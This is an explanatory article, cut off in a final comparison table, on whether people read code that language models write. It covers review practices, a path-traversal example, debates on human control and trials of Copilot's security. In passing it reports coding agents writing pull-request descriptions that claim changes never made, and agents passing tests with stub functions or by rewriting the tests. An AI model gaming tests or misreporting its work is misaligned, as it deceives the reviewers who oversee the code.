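# Whether people inspect the code that language models write for them

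## What inspecting generated code involves

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write computer programs as well as prose. They produce a program as text in Python, JavaScript or another programming language, which a computer later executes. Programmers have taken this up quickly. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, 31% of developers reported using AI agents that carry out programming tasks on their own, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 put the figure at 59%, as Wu, Wermke and colleagues note in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Someone can read the program before anyone uses it, but how useful that is depends on whether people do read it and what they see when they do.

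The hope that readable code would help people stay in control rests on code being easier to inspect than the model that wrote it. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can read through them to find where the model will do something harmful. Programming languages are designed for people to read, and a programmer can read a program, test it on chosen inputs and decline to run it. Even someone who distrusts the model, or doesn't know why it wrote the code, can therefore judge the result in principle. Software vendors offer their users a practical version of this argument. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* lists inspecting an agent's changes before adding them to a project among the ways users "remain in charge of what reaches your codebase".

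### What there is to look at

Models deliver code in three main ways, and each puts something different in front of the reader.

With completion, the model proposes code while the programmer types. GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant, a tool that suggests code for a person to accept or copy. Its proposals appear as dimmed text at the cursor and run from the rest of a line to a whole block. According to Microsoft's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, the programmer presses Tab to accept the proposal, Escape to dismiss it, or another key combination to take only the next word. Copilot also proposes follow-on edits elsewhere in the file, for instance to code that uses a function whose inputs the programmer has just changed. The proposed code is usually short, and it sits inside code the programmer is already thinking about. But the programmer accepts it with the same single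 keystroke whether or not they have read it.

A chat answer contains a block of code, often with an explanation around it. Microsoft's *Examine GitHub Copilot Chat view features* describes how a person can copy the block, insert it at the cursor or press a button that applies it to a file. With the button, Copilot determines where the changes belong and fits them into the existing code, so the file may need checking even if the block in the chat window was fine.

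A coding agent is a model that carries out a programming task in many steps, editing files and running commands itself. The person describes the result they want and later receives a set of changed files. To inspect them, the person usually reads a diff, which shows the lines that were added, removed or altered. Where several people share a project, the agent may open a pull request, a proposed change submitted for review before it joins the shared code. In code review, someone reads the proposed change and approves, questions or rejects it. If a project requires approvals, the person who set Copilot to work cannot supply one for its pull request, and GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells them to find another reviewer.

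These are ways of delivering code more than separate products. For example, the chat window in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, now also runs agents, according to Microsoft's *Use chat in VS Code*.

Code written by an agent may run before anyone has read it, so inspecting it "before it runs" has to mean something like before it runs where it could do damage. VS Code can list an agent's pending edits with buttons to keep or undo each one, but the editor has already saved those edits to disk, so anyone who starts the program runs the new code whether or not they have read it. The list also omits changes the agent made through terminal commands or scripts, and Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* advises users to look for those separately. GitHub explains that the Copilot agent on its platform can run automated tests in its own environment before it submits anything.

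The code competes for a reviewer's attention with the log of the agent's session, which shows its running commentary and the tools it used, and with the pull request description, which the agent may have written. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that 1.7% of such requests had descriptions badly at odds with the code, including claims of changes that the agent had never made. Although that rate is low, a reviewer who reads only an accurate description has still not inspected the code. Reviewers also generally don't know how much checking has already been done. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes them as working from visible artifacts without full knowledge of how a person and a model produced them.

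Some of an agent's actions don't show up in the code it writes. For example, a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password. For this reason, Wu and colleagues treat code review and action approval as separate tasks. In action approval, a person says yes or no when an agent asks to run a command, read a file or use a service. How often the agent asks depends on its settings, which have changed quickly. In March 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked by default for approval of every file write and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). According to Anthropic's manual, sessions in a terminal or VS Code in later versions start by default in a mode where a second model reviews the actions instead of the user. Users who want to see each edit before the agent makes it have to choose a different mode.

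### From readable code to faults that someone stops

Code is inspectable if a person could read and check it before it runs. Inspection is actually reading the code to judge it. Oversight is inspection, or another check, that finds faults and leads someone to stop or repair them.

Code can be inspectable even if nobody reads it. In vibe coding, a person makes software by instructing a model and accepts its code without reading it, but that code is as inspectable as any other. A person can also read a change carefully and still let a fault through, in which case they inspected the code but oversight failed for that fault.

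For reading to amount to oversight, four things have to happen:

1. Someone opens the code and looks at the lines themselves, as opposed to the summary above them.
2. They understand it. They can say what the lines do, and with what inputs, in the place where the program will run.
3. They notice the flaw. This is harder than it sounds, because a flaw is often something missing, and nothing on the screen marks the gap.
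4. They act on it, by repairing the code, sending it back or refusing to merge it (that is, to add it to the shared code).

Each step depends on the one before, so losses compound. Written out, the chance that a reader stops a given flaw is

P(opened) × P(understood, if opened) × P(noticed, if understood) × P(acted on, if noticed).

For a hypothetical example, a team that succeeds 80% of the time at each of the four steps would stop about 41% of flaws (0.8⁴).

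Inspection can fail at each step for different reasons. Someone short of time may never open the diff. At the second step, people have trouble understanding unfamiliar code, as they did well before language models. Wu and colleagues cite work by Bacchelli and Bird in which reviewers struggled most with understanding the change. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could plausibly do harm at any of the first three steps. A flaw that someone has noticed can still go out because the deadline is tomorrow or because the reader judges it harmless.

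A study may measure one of these steps well and show nothing about the others. VS Code, for example, has a button for marking a file as reviewed, but a researcher who counted the clicks in the logs wouldn't learn whether anyone understood the code. Studies of the comments, approvals and merges in a project's history describe review activity and its outcomes, but *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that they offer limited insight into how individual reviewers assess the changes. Experiments in which researchers plant a flaw and ask people to look for it measure whether people notice flaws when told to read the code, but not how often they read it in their ordinary work.

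### A function that should open files in one folder only

A short example shows how the second and third steps come apart. Suppose a program keeps documents in a folder called `/safedir` and lets users request a file by its path, the text that states where the file lies among the computer's folders. A programmer wants a function that opens files in that folder and no others. The task comes from an experiment on coding assistants, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues' *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), in which the assistant often produced a check of this kind:

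```python
def open_safe(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(path)
```

The function opens a file only if its path begins with the characters `/safedir`; otherwise it returns nothing. It correctly opens `/safedir/report.txt` and returns nothing for `/etc/passwd`, where Unix systems list their user accounts.

The check compares text, so it accepts the path `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, which begins with `/safedir`. But the operating system treats the two dots as "the folder above", so it goes from `/safedir` up to the top of the file system, then down into `etc`, and opens the list of accounts.

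This is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a program do what it should not. Programmers call this type path traversal. MITRE's *CWE-22*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, includes nearly the same mistake in a Java example, where the program checks that a path starts with `/safe_dir/` but an attacker can still delete a file outside that folder. The entry dates from 2006, so programmers were making this error before language models wrote code for them.

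A request can also reach files outside `/safedir` without using two dots. A symbolic link is a folder entry that points to a file or folder somewhere else. If `/safedir/latest` is a link to `/etc/passwd`, a request for `/safedir/latest` contains nothing suspicious but still opens the list of accounts. The function also opens `/safedir2/salaries.txt` because that path begins with the characters `/safedir`, even though `/safedir2` is a different folder.

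A programmer who spots the dots may fix only half the problem by simplifying the path before checking it. Python's `abspath` function turns `/safedir/../etc/passwd` into `/etc/passwd`, which the check then rejects. But `abspath` works only on the text of the path and doesn't look up links on the disk. The manual for *os.path*, Python's module for handling paths, warns that simplifying a path this way can change its meaning if it contains a symbolic link. One of the Python fixes in MITRE's own entry, written for a slightly different mistake, stops the dots but would still follow a link out of the folder, even though the same entry elsewhere recommends resolving links before any check. Perry and colleagues graded a solution to their task as secure only if it blocked both routes out of the folder.

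Tidying the path before checking it also fails to block access to a neighbouring folder whose name begins with the permitted folder's name. CIRCL, a computer security centre in Luxembourg, warns about a published Python package that tidied the path and then compared only the opening characters. With `/x/docs` as the permitted folder, a request for `../docs_secret/leak.txt` became `/x/docs_secret/leak.txt`, which the package accepted because it begins with `/x/docs`. Every release from May 2023 up to the then current one had the flaw. Resolving links first does not help either if the code still compares the paths character by character, as GitHub explains in the documentation for CodeQL, its tool for finding flaws in code.

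A full repair resolves the path first and then compares whole folder names:

```python
import os

SAFE = os.path.realpath("/safedir")

def open_safe(path):
    real = os.path.realpath(path)
    if os.path.commonpath([SAFE, real]) != SAFE:
        return None
    return open(real)
```

The function `realpath` resolves the dots and links in a path and returns its actual location. The code also applies it to `/safedir`, because if that folder were itself a link and left unresolved, every legitimate request would fail. `commonpath` returns the longest run of whole folder names that two paths share from the start. For `/safedir` and `/safedir2/salaries.txt` that is `/`, the top of the file system, so the code refuses the request. A reviewer has to know that this check needs `commonpath` and not the similarly named `commonprefix`, which compares paths character by character and which Python's manual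 calls "not secure" for finding a common path.

The three versions treat the same requests as follows:

| Path requested | Original check | Path tidied with `abspath` first | Full repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/safedir/report.txt` | opens | opens | opens |
| `/etc/passwd` | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| `/safedir/../etc/passwd` | opens | refuses | refuses |
| `/safedir/latest`, a link to `/etc/passwd` | opens | opens | refuses |
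| `/safedir2/salaries.txt` | opens | opens | refuses |

Even the full repair assumes that nobody can change the folders while the function runs. An attacker who can swap a file for a link after the function checks it but before the function opens it may still get past the check.

A student a few weeks into Python could explain each of the original four lines and would probably approve the function. The flaw lies in what the operating system does with the path afterwards, which the code doesn't show. Only a reader who already knows how paths resolve will think to check that. Testing requires the same knowledge, because all three versions behave identically on the first two paths in the table.

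## Three views on whether readable code gives people control

A student can read all four lines of `open_safe` and approve it, even though it can open files outside `/safedir`. People who work with generated code disagree about how to handle such cases. Some would make sure the reader understands the code and is accountable for it. Others doubt that any reader will keep catching such flaws when most of the code is fine. A third group would rely less on the reader and more on limiting what the program can do, for example by running it where the only files are those in `/safedir`, so that the flaw exposes nothing else.

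### People stay in charge because they read, edit and reject

For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 experienced developers work with agents and surveyed 99 more. They concluded that professionals "carefully control the agents through planning and supervision".

This control starts before there is any code to read. Most of the developers they watched wrote a plan themselves or revised one that the agent had drafted, then gave it to the agent a little at a time, with a median of under two steps per prompt. Two developers had plans of about 70 steps and never let the agent carry out more than six at once. This should also keep each diff short enough to read properly. Developers who found something wrong in the code either told the agent to change it or changed it themselves.

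Their reasons had a lot to do with responsibility. One respondent reviewed the agent's work independently because "I am responsible for all code and deliverables". Another never let an agent run on its own and wrote, "I am always reading the output and steering". Many also said they could use agents well only because they already knew the field. On this account, the developer still decides what goes into the program, even when an agent writes the code.

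But Huang and colleagues use "control" to mean more than inspection. Nine of the 13 reviewed every change, all of them while working on familiar tasks. Three others, working on unfamiliar tasks, did not necessarily read the code. They watched the agent's decisions, tried out the program and refused to let the agent install some additional software. Huang and colleagues count them as in control too, so the paper's title is a weaker claim about reading code than it may seem.

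Some projects have made the habit a rule. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs Android phones and most web servers, has thousands of contributors. Under its rules page *AI Coding Assistants*, the person who submits a change is responsible for "reviewing all AI-generated code" and takes full responsibility for the contribution. That person also adds a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to certify that they have the right to submit the code. AI agents may not add one. The policy grew out of a meeting of the kernel's maintainers, who decide which changes go in. Sasha Levin pressed them for a written consensus, and they agreed that human accountability was non-negotiable, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

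The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* require contributors to do more than read the code they submit. They must understand all of it and "be able to defend everything" in it. A maintainer can't see whether a contributor read a change before sending it, but can ask how it works. If the contributor can't answer, the maintainer may reject the change without a detailed review. This puts most of the work on the person who generated the code and saves the time of reviewers and maintainers, which the guidelines call "a scarce resource". Contributors can also expect more scrutiny when a tool produced more of the change.

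Dave Hansen proposed the guidelines in *Documentation: Provide guidelines for tool-generated content*, where he wrote that they contain "fundamentally no new or unique rules". Kernel developers have long submitted changes made by automatic tools and taken personal responsibility for them.

Holding people accountable for code gives them a reason to read it but not the knowledge to see a flaw. A contributor could explain every line of `open_safe`, sincerely defend it and still be wrong. Enforcement is also uncertain because Levin promised to write the policy down but didn't commit to enforcing it.

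### Reading lapses, or it fails

Thomas Depierre, who blogs about software, argues in *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument* (2026) that "a human reviews it" is a poor defence of coding assistants. He often hears users say that an assistant is like an intern, keen and frequently wrong, so an experienced developer should read everything it writes. He accepts the comparison and asks how much effort reading everything would take.

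Most code review in the industry is light, he argues, and good mainly for spreading knowledge of changes and enforcing surface-level rules. An unreliable author needs a reader who goes slowly enough to find defects. He takes two limits for that kind of reading from research on code review: a session longer than about an hour stops being worthwhile, and reviewers find few defects when they read faster than about 400 lines an hour. The most a developer can properly review in a day is therefore

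sessions per day × 400 lines.

Depierre guesses that developers average two review sessions a day, which comes to 800 lines. His most generous assumption, 40 sessions in a working week, gives 3,200 lines a day. The total has to cover tests, configuration and boilerplate (routine code that differs little from one program to the next) as well as the interesting parts. A developer who promises both full review and a huge increase in output will have to give up one of them. Depierre suspects the true limit is lower still. The research studied people reading code written by other people, and he cites tentative evidence that those who review an assistant's code find fewer defects but feel surer that they found them all.

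The number of sessions is the weak part of the calculation, because Depierre says he found no research on how long reviewers need to recover between them. The ceiling also matters only to people who would otherwise exceed it. Someone who adds 200 lines a day can read them all in half an hour at his recommended speed. His argument is therefore strong against claims that developers can work very much faster and still review all the code, but much weaker when applied to developers who hand over a step or two at a time, as those in Huang's study did.

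*Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* argues that review would be difficult even with plenty of time. Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand are unlikely to get anywhere until they understand it, which the essay calls an "objective built-in control gate". An assistant lets them produce the change without that understanding. They then have to judge the result, which, according to the essay, takes a better grasp of the system than making the change without help.

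The most general version of the worry dates from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about operators in automated industrial plants. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, pointed out that companies automate a process because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly.

She cited experiments on vigilance which found that even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She added that operators stop monitoring effectively when the machinery has worked acceptably for a long time. Managers may require them to keep a log, but she noted that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Someone could likewise click VS Code's button for marking a file as reviewed without taking in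 the code.

The loss of skill is a slower problem. Bainbridge argued that operators learn how a plant behaves by running it and seeing the results, and that they lose this knowledge when they only watch. The automated plants of her time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and she did not expect later generations to have the same skills. If the same is true of programmers, today's reviewers may be good at spotting a bad path check because they spent years writing path checks, and their successors may not have that experience.

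The last difficulty she raised is that if a company uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the job, it is unclear why anyone should prefer the human's judgement when the two disagree. She concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later reviewed the experiments on such lapses in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Researchers had mostly studied automation bias separately from complacency, which means monitoring an automatic system too little. Automation bias can make people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or do something wrong because the machine suggested it. Parasuraman and Manzey explained both problems through attention. Complacency appears when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Reviewers who have their own work to finish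 are in that position.

*AI and the ironies of automation* extends Bainbridge's analysis to office workers who are supposed to monitor AI agents and step in if something goes wrong. The comparison is weaker for code, because a diff doesn't change while someone reads it. The half-hour limit comes from watching displays for rare events, and Bainbridge's impossible task partly consists of checking a computer in real time. Someone reading a diff can stop, look up what `realpath` does, run the code and return to it the next morning, which is a real advantage of inspectable code.

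Her points about reliability and skill don't depend on time pressure, and they seem to apply more as models improve. If only one change in a hundred contains a serious flaw, a reviewer gets little practice at finding flaws. Better models would make each change safer but would probably also make reviewers less alert. Researchers would have to measure whether fewer flaws get past review overall.

Bainbridge did allow that people could check a computer's decisions in detail, but only if the computer used methods and criteria the operator could understand and worked at a rate the operator could follow, even if that was technically less efficient. Developers who give an agent a step or two at a time roughly meet this condition, but the work goes more slowly as a result.

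### Control belongs somewhere other than the lines

Dan Shapiro has proposed a scale of AI-assisted programming modelled on the levels of driving automation, which the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) summarises in *The Five Levels*. In the early stages, people review every line. Further up the scale, the person becomes a full-time code reviewer, and then something like the manager of an engineering team. In the final stage, the "dark factory", nobody looks at the code.

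A three-person team at the company StrongDM has tried to build a software factory, which it uses to make software that manages user permissions. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) gives the team's rules as "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans". People write specifications, and agents write the code and keep revising it until it passes the checks.

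Justin McCarthy, the company's co-founder, attributes the decision to a change in the models. He says earlier models accumulated mistakes when they worked on the same program repeatedly, until it collapsed, but with a model released in October 2024, long runs "began to compound correctness rather than error". If he is right, an agent can find and repair many of the faults that a reviewer would otherwise have to catch, but only if it gets good feedback.

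Ordinary tests turned out to be too weak. The agents took shortcuts, such as writing a function that simply returns "true" whatever happens, which is enough to pass a narrow test. They could also rewrite tests stored alongside the code. The team therefore describes whole tasks from a user's point of view and often keeps these scenarios outside the codebase. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set, the examples that researchers keep back when they train a model so that they can check whether it learned something general. Simulated users work through the scenarios, and a language model can judge the results. The team's measure of success, which it calls satisfaction, is

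satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs observed.

The team had agents build working imitations of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour. The imitations have no usage limits, and the team can use them to simulate failures that would be dangerous on the real services.

Willison visited StrongDM's AI team and wrote about it in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026). The imitation services impressed him most. He also found the hidden scenarios fascinating and compared them to an outside team of aggressive testers. He considered security software the last thing one would expect people to build from unreviewed code. He thought the most consequential question in software development now was how anyone can prove that software works when agents write both the program and its tests. The team suggests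 spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on model use, and he wrote that about $20,000 a month would make the approach "far less interesting" to him.

Willison's and McCarthy's accounts show that a team can work this way, but neither says how many faults reached users, so we can't tell how safe the results are. The satisfaction score can also miss faults because it covers only situations in the scenarios. If the simulated users request only documents they are allowed to see, the original `open_safe` would score perfectly.

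Another objection is legal and, like the kernel developers' concern, is about who is responsible for the code. At StrongDM no person reviewed the code, wrote the tests or built the imitation services. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that this makes it hard to trace a fault to a responsible party, because existing legal frameworks "assume someone, somewhere, looked at the work".

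The factory looks less strange beside a historical precedent. In the 1950s the FORTRAN compiler began translating programs into machine instructions that programmers had previously written by hand. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) recounts that checking each generated instruction became less practical, and people found other grounds for trust. They proved compilers correct, ran standard test suites and compared the behaviour of different compilers on random programs. Programmers today rarely read the machine instructions, and few people would say that programmers have lost control of their software as a result.

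Ferris and Bonilla consider the precedent useful but limited. Unlike compilers, coding agents have to guess at intentions that the user never fully stated, and they may change their own tests. The missing statement of intent looks like the more serious difference. A compiler is correct if the machine instructions do exactly what the source program specifies. But a request like "Let users open files in this folder" doesn't specify what should happen with a link that points outside the folder. Someone has to decide that before anyone can prove that the agent's code is right, and they may discover the question by reading the code.

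The case that Ferris and Bonilla studied suggests that people who cannot read code gain the most from controls that don't depend on reading it. The operator of a healthcare platform built it with coding agents, although she had no training in software engineering and could not have usefully read the code. She approved the agents' proposed approach, tried out the results on a private copy of the system and decided what went live. The agents had no access to production data, and this limit worked whether or not she understood the code. Even so, some of the automatic checks she relied on gave false reassurance.

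Another proposal keeps the person and changes what they look at. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, argue that researchers have concentrated on what agents can do alone and neglected how people supervise them. They define the verifiability of an agent's output as

V = E[A(s, y\*)],

where s is the person's verdict on the output, y\* is the correct verdict, A measures how well the two agree and E is the average over many outputs and tasks. An output is verifiable, in other words, to the extent that people judge it correctly. Code can be perfectly inspectable and score badly on this measure. `open_safe` would do well with a security specialist and probably badly with our student.

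No single form of presentation therefore suits everybody. Wang and colleagues want agents to choose material that fits the task and the user, rather than default to tests or diffs. For a program that processes data, an agent might summarise the main steps, including how it handled missing values. For a web page, it might show the page. They are sceptical of tests that the same AI wrote along with the code, because these aren't independent evidence and the user has to check them too.

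This would plausibly help most with faults that people can recognise once they see them, such as a broken layout or a wrongly handled blank. Security flaws are harder to catch this way, because a preview of a document viewer looks the same with either version of `open_safe` behind it. The agent would also select the evidence about its own work, and some agents already write pull requests describing changes they never made. Wang and colleagues leave open how to evaluate such methods and how much material people can take in before their judgement suffers.

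Most teams work somewhere between the kernel's rules and the dark factory. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026) observes that the factory gives up both human coding and human review, since review becomes the bottleneck once machines write the code. On ordinary teams, people and agents change the same code. She considers this the harder case and compares it to self-driving cars sharing roads with human drivers. She explored an automatic gate that a pull request would have to pass before a person was asked to review it.

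The blogger ezyang (2025) would keep human review but change its purpose. In the ideal case, reviewers would trust the model's low-level decisions, as they trust those of senior colleagues they have worked with for years, and would read the code to maintain a shared understanding of what the system should do. That is a good reason to keep reading code even if reviewers find few flaws. But this approach relies on the low-level decisions being sound, and the flaw in `open_safe` is a low-level decision.

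### What would settle the disagreement

Much of the dispute turns on facts that researchers can measure:

- **Do users notice flaws in code that a model wrote?** The kernel's rule relies on contributors who can recognise a bad change. If competent programmers often accept one, making them responsible for it won't be enough.
- **Do they know when they have missed something?** People who feel unsure can ask a colleague or run another test. People who are confident and wrong will probably merge the code.
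- **Do they read generated code at work?** The developers in Huang's study knew that researchers were watching. Habits may be different on a busy afternoon with nobody looking.
- **How many flaws does careful reading find?** This limits what review can achieve even in a team where everyone reads everything.
- **Can reading keep pace?** Depierre's ceiling is harmless if people generate less than they can review. It becomes a serious problem if agents produce several times as much.
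- **Can other checks stand in for reading?** Tests, AI reviewers and limits on access could make up for a great deal of missed reading if they catch what people miss. If they share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code, a team that stops reading loses a check and gets little in return.

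## Whether users of coding assistants notice insecure suggestions

GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021, and within months researchers were testing how secure its suggestions were. The first tests had no human participants. Later experiments gave an assistant to some programmers but not others and compared the code the two groups wrote.

Comparing code written with and without an assistant is an indirect way to find out whether users notice flaws. If people with an assistant write worse code, they are probably letting bad suggestions through. If their code is no worse, they may have caught the bad suggestions, or the suggestions may have been about as flawed as the code they would have written without help.

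### How often the suggestions were insecure

For *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues wrote 89 unfinished programs and had Copilot complete them. They worked mainly from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses. For each weakness they could test, they wrote three programs that could easily be completed with working code that contained it. They requested up to 25 completions of each program, discarded those that wouldn't compile, and checked the remaining 1,689 with CodeQL or by hand. About 41% had the weakness in question, as did 39% of Copilot's top-ranked suggestions, which users see first.

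Pearce and colleagues chose situations where a mistake was likely, so their result doesn't mean that 40% of all Copilot's code was insecure. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) cites a test on ordinary programming exercises in which Copilot produced certain weaknesses only about 2% of the time. But Pearce and colleagues checked each program for a single weakness, so some of the programs they counted as clean may have had others.

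Researchers traced Copilot's insecure suggestions to the way it continues a program, which is with the code that its training makes most likely. That code may not be the safest. For example, programmers once considered MD5 good enough for scrambling stored passwords. It no longer is, but old code still uses it, and Copilot kept suggesting similarly outdated methods. Someone reading such a suggestion would see familiar, working code, and would object only if they knew that the advice had changed.

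NYU Tandon's *Award-winning Tandon researchers are exposing the flaws underwriting AI-generated code* reports the researchers' view that experienced programmers can catch insecure suggestions easily enough when they review the code, but inexperienced ones may not.

Developers keep some insecure suggestions. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) examined generated code that developers had put into public projects. About 30% of the snippets had security weaknesses, according to Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*. The developers who kept those snippets either missed the weaknesses or didn't mind them. But nobody knows how many insecure suggestions they had already rejected, so we can't tell from this figure how often they notice one.

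All these numbers describe models that are now long out of date. Even recent papers can cover old models. *LLM-CSEC* (Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan, 2025) examined code from ten models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 2, which newer models had already replaced. The 40% figure helps explain why researchers began to worry, but it is not an estimate for the models people use in late 2026.

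### Whether people with an assistant write less secure code

Sandoval and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 58 people, nearly all of them computer science students. The researchers gave half of them an assistant modelled on Copilot that ran on code-cushman-001, an early OpenAI model. Participants had two weeks to complete a shopping-list program in C by writing 11 functions, for example to add an item, swap two items or save the list to a file. The program stored its items as a linked list, in which each item holds the memory address of the next. C programmers must manage memory themselves, so small mistakes in such a program can create serious vulnerabilities. Three of the researchers then read the submissions together without knowing who had used the assistant.

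An ordinary statistical test would have asked whether the two groups differed. The trouble is that a small study can easily miss a real difference, so finding none would not have shown that the assistant was safe. Sandoval and colleagues instead used a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a new treatment's side effects are not unacceptably worse. They had to choose in advance how much worse they would tolerate, and they chose 10%. With μ as the average number of severe bugs per line of code, the test weighs two hypotheses:

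- H₀: μ(assisted) is more than 1.10 × μ(control)
- H₁: μ(assisted) is less than 1.10 × μ(control)

If the data are hard to reconcile with H₀, the researchers can reject it and conclude that the assistant raises the rate of severe bugs by less than 10%, but not that it has no effect. The 10% margin is a convention from medicine, and they acknowledge that an organisation with more to lose might want a stricter one.

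Sandoval and colleagues' result depends on which functions they count. For all functions that compiled, the p-value was 0.04. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this favourable if H₀ were true, and researchers usually reject H₀ when it is below 0.05. For functions that also passed the basic tests, the p-value was 0.06, slightly above that threshold. Sandoval and colleagues consider flaws in working functions more worrying, because people are more likely to use that code.

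The result also depends on the measure. On average, the assisted students had fewer severe bugs per line than the control group, but slightly more per compiling function (2.21 against 2.09). They handed in 204 functions that compiled, with 451 severe bugs in total, while the control group handed in 139, with 290. An assistant that leaves the rate of flaws unchanged can still increase the number of flaws if people write more code with it.

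Both groups did badly, with about two severe bugs per function, partly because the standard was strict. The researchers expected students to check every pointer, and the most common bug was a missing check for a null pointer, an address that points to nothing.

Perry and colleagues got a less reassuring result with shorter tasks that each tested a particular piece of security knowledge. Their 47 participants were mostly students, with a few professionals. The researchers randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant based on a stronger Codex model and 14 to work without one. All participants could search the web and had two hours for six tasks, one of which the researchers later dropped because its wording was too vague.

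The shares of participants who wrote a secure answer, whether or not it worked properly, were:

| Task | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files in one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number as text (C) | 21% | 14% |

People without an assistant did better on all of the first four tasks. The results of the last task are hard to interpret because some participants solved an easier version, such as printing the number instead of returning it, which left fewer opportunities for mistakes. The assisted group was also more likely to write code that failed on very large numbers.

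The control group had only 14 people, so each one counts for about 7 percentage points. The large gap on message signing comes from three secure answers in that group and one from the 33 people in the other group.

Another problem is that the paper has two different figures for the control group on the database task. The main danger in that task is SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into an input such as a name field and the database runs them. Perry and colleagues write that 36% of the assisted group and 7% of the control group produced code with this flaw, a difference they report as significant (p = 0.041). But their detailed breakdown gives 21% for the control group, and its categories add up to 100% only with that number. If three of the 14 people in the control group made the mistake instead of one, the same kind of test gives a p-value of about 0.32, so the difference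 could easily be chance.

Perry and colleagues' main finding is that people with an assistant wrote "significantly less secure code". They also ran a regression that controlled for whether people were students, whether they had taken a security class and how long they had been programming. Across all five tasks, the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, but the p-value was 0.056, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

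The results for the individual tasks are also inconclusive. Running five tests gives five chances of a false positive, so Perry and colleagues used a correction that required the smallest of the five p-values to be below 0.01. The smallest, for encryption, was 0.018, which missed that threshold. For two of the tasks, the regression also counted partly secure answers as secure, which could hide some of the assistant's effect. The results suggest that the assistant did harm, but the evidence is weaker than the headline implies.

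In the same regression, people who had not taken a security class were also less likely to write secure code, by about the same margin as people who had the assistant. Knowledge of security seems to have mattered at least as much as having the assistant.

Two later trials had every participant work both with Copilot and without it, on different problems. Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, recruited 25 people, most of them graduate students who had never used Copilot. They had an hour for each of two problems in C. One was a sign-in function, and the other, which proved harder, processed a file of transactions. The researchers gave each working solution a security score:

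score = 100 − (vulnerabilities found ÷ vulnerabilities possible) × 100

On the sign-in problem, the median score was 81.8 with or without Copilot. On the harder problem, it was 54.2 with Copilot and 41.7 without. Asare and colleagues say that Copilot use was associated with more secure solutions to the harder problem, but only 18 people produced a working solution, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.36). Path traversal, the flaw in `open_safe`, appeared in four solutions written with Copilot and seven written without it. These numbers are too small to show that Copilot helped, but they don't suggest that it did harm.

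Mousavi and colleagues hired 44 professional developers through a freelancing site and had them write Java code with a version of Copilot that ran on GPT-4o. The tasks used two security APIs, which are ready-made sets of functions for things like encryption. The easier task was to open a secure connection to a server. The harder one used OAuth, which lets an application read a person's Gmail, for example, without learning their password.

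All the developers got the easier task working, but those with Copilot took 14 minutes on average and those without it took 26. On the OAuth task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it.

None of the solutions was fully secure, with or without Copilot. On the connection task, 19 of the 22 developers without Copilot and 18 of the 22 with it used an outdated encryption standard or failed to specify one. Nobody's code checked that the server's certificate, its proof of identity, matched the server the program meant to contact. Every OAuth solution that the researchers checked also lacked several standard protections. Two other mistakes, accepting any certificate and sending data without encryption, were slightly less common with Copilot, but at most two developers in each group made either one.

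Mousavi and colleagues conclude that Copilot did not significantly improve security and did not appear to add risk. But their study was unlikely to detect added risk, because an assistant can't make a mistake more common when everyone in the control group already makes it.

### Why the results differ

The trials varied in so many ways at once that no single difference can explain their results:

| Trial | Participants | Model | Work | What participants knew about the purpose | Effect on security |
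|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58, nearly all students | code-cushman-001 | One C program over two weeks | It was about the assistant's effect on writing code | Small; at most 10% more severe bugs per line on one of two tests |
| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | A stronger Codex model | Five short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C | The problems were "security-related" | Worse on four tasks; pooled result just short of significance |
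| Asare and colleagues | 25, mostly graduate students | Copilot, based on Codex | Two problems in C | They should write secure code | No significant difference |
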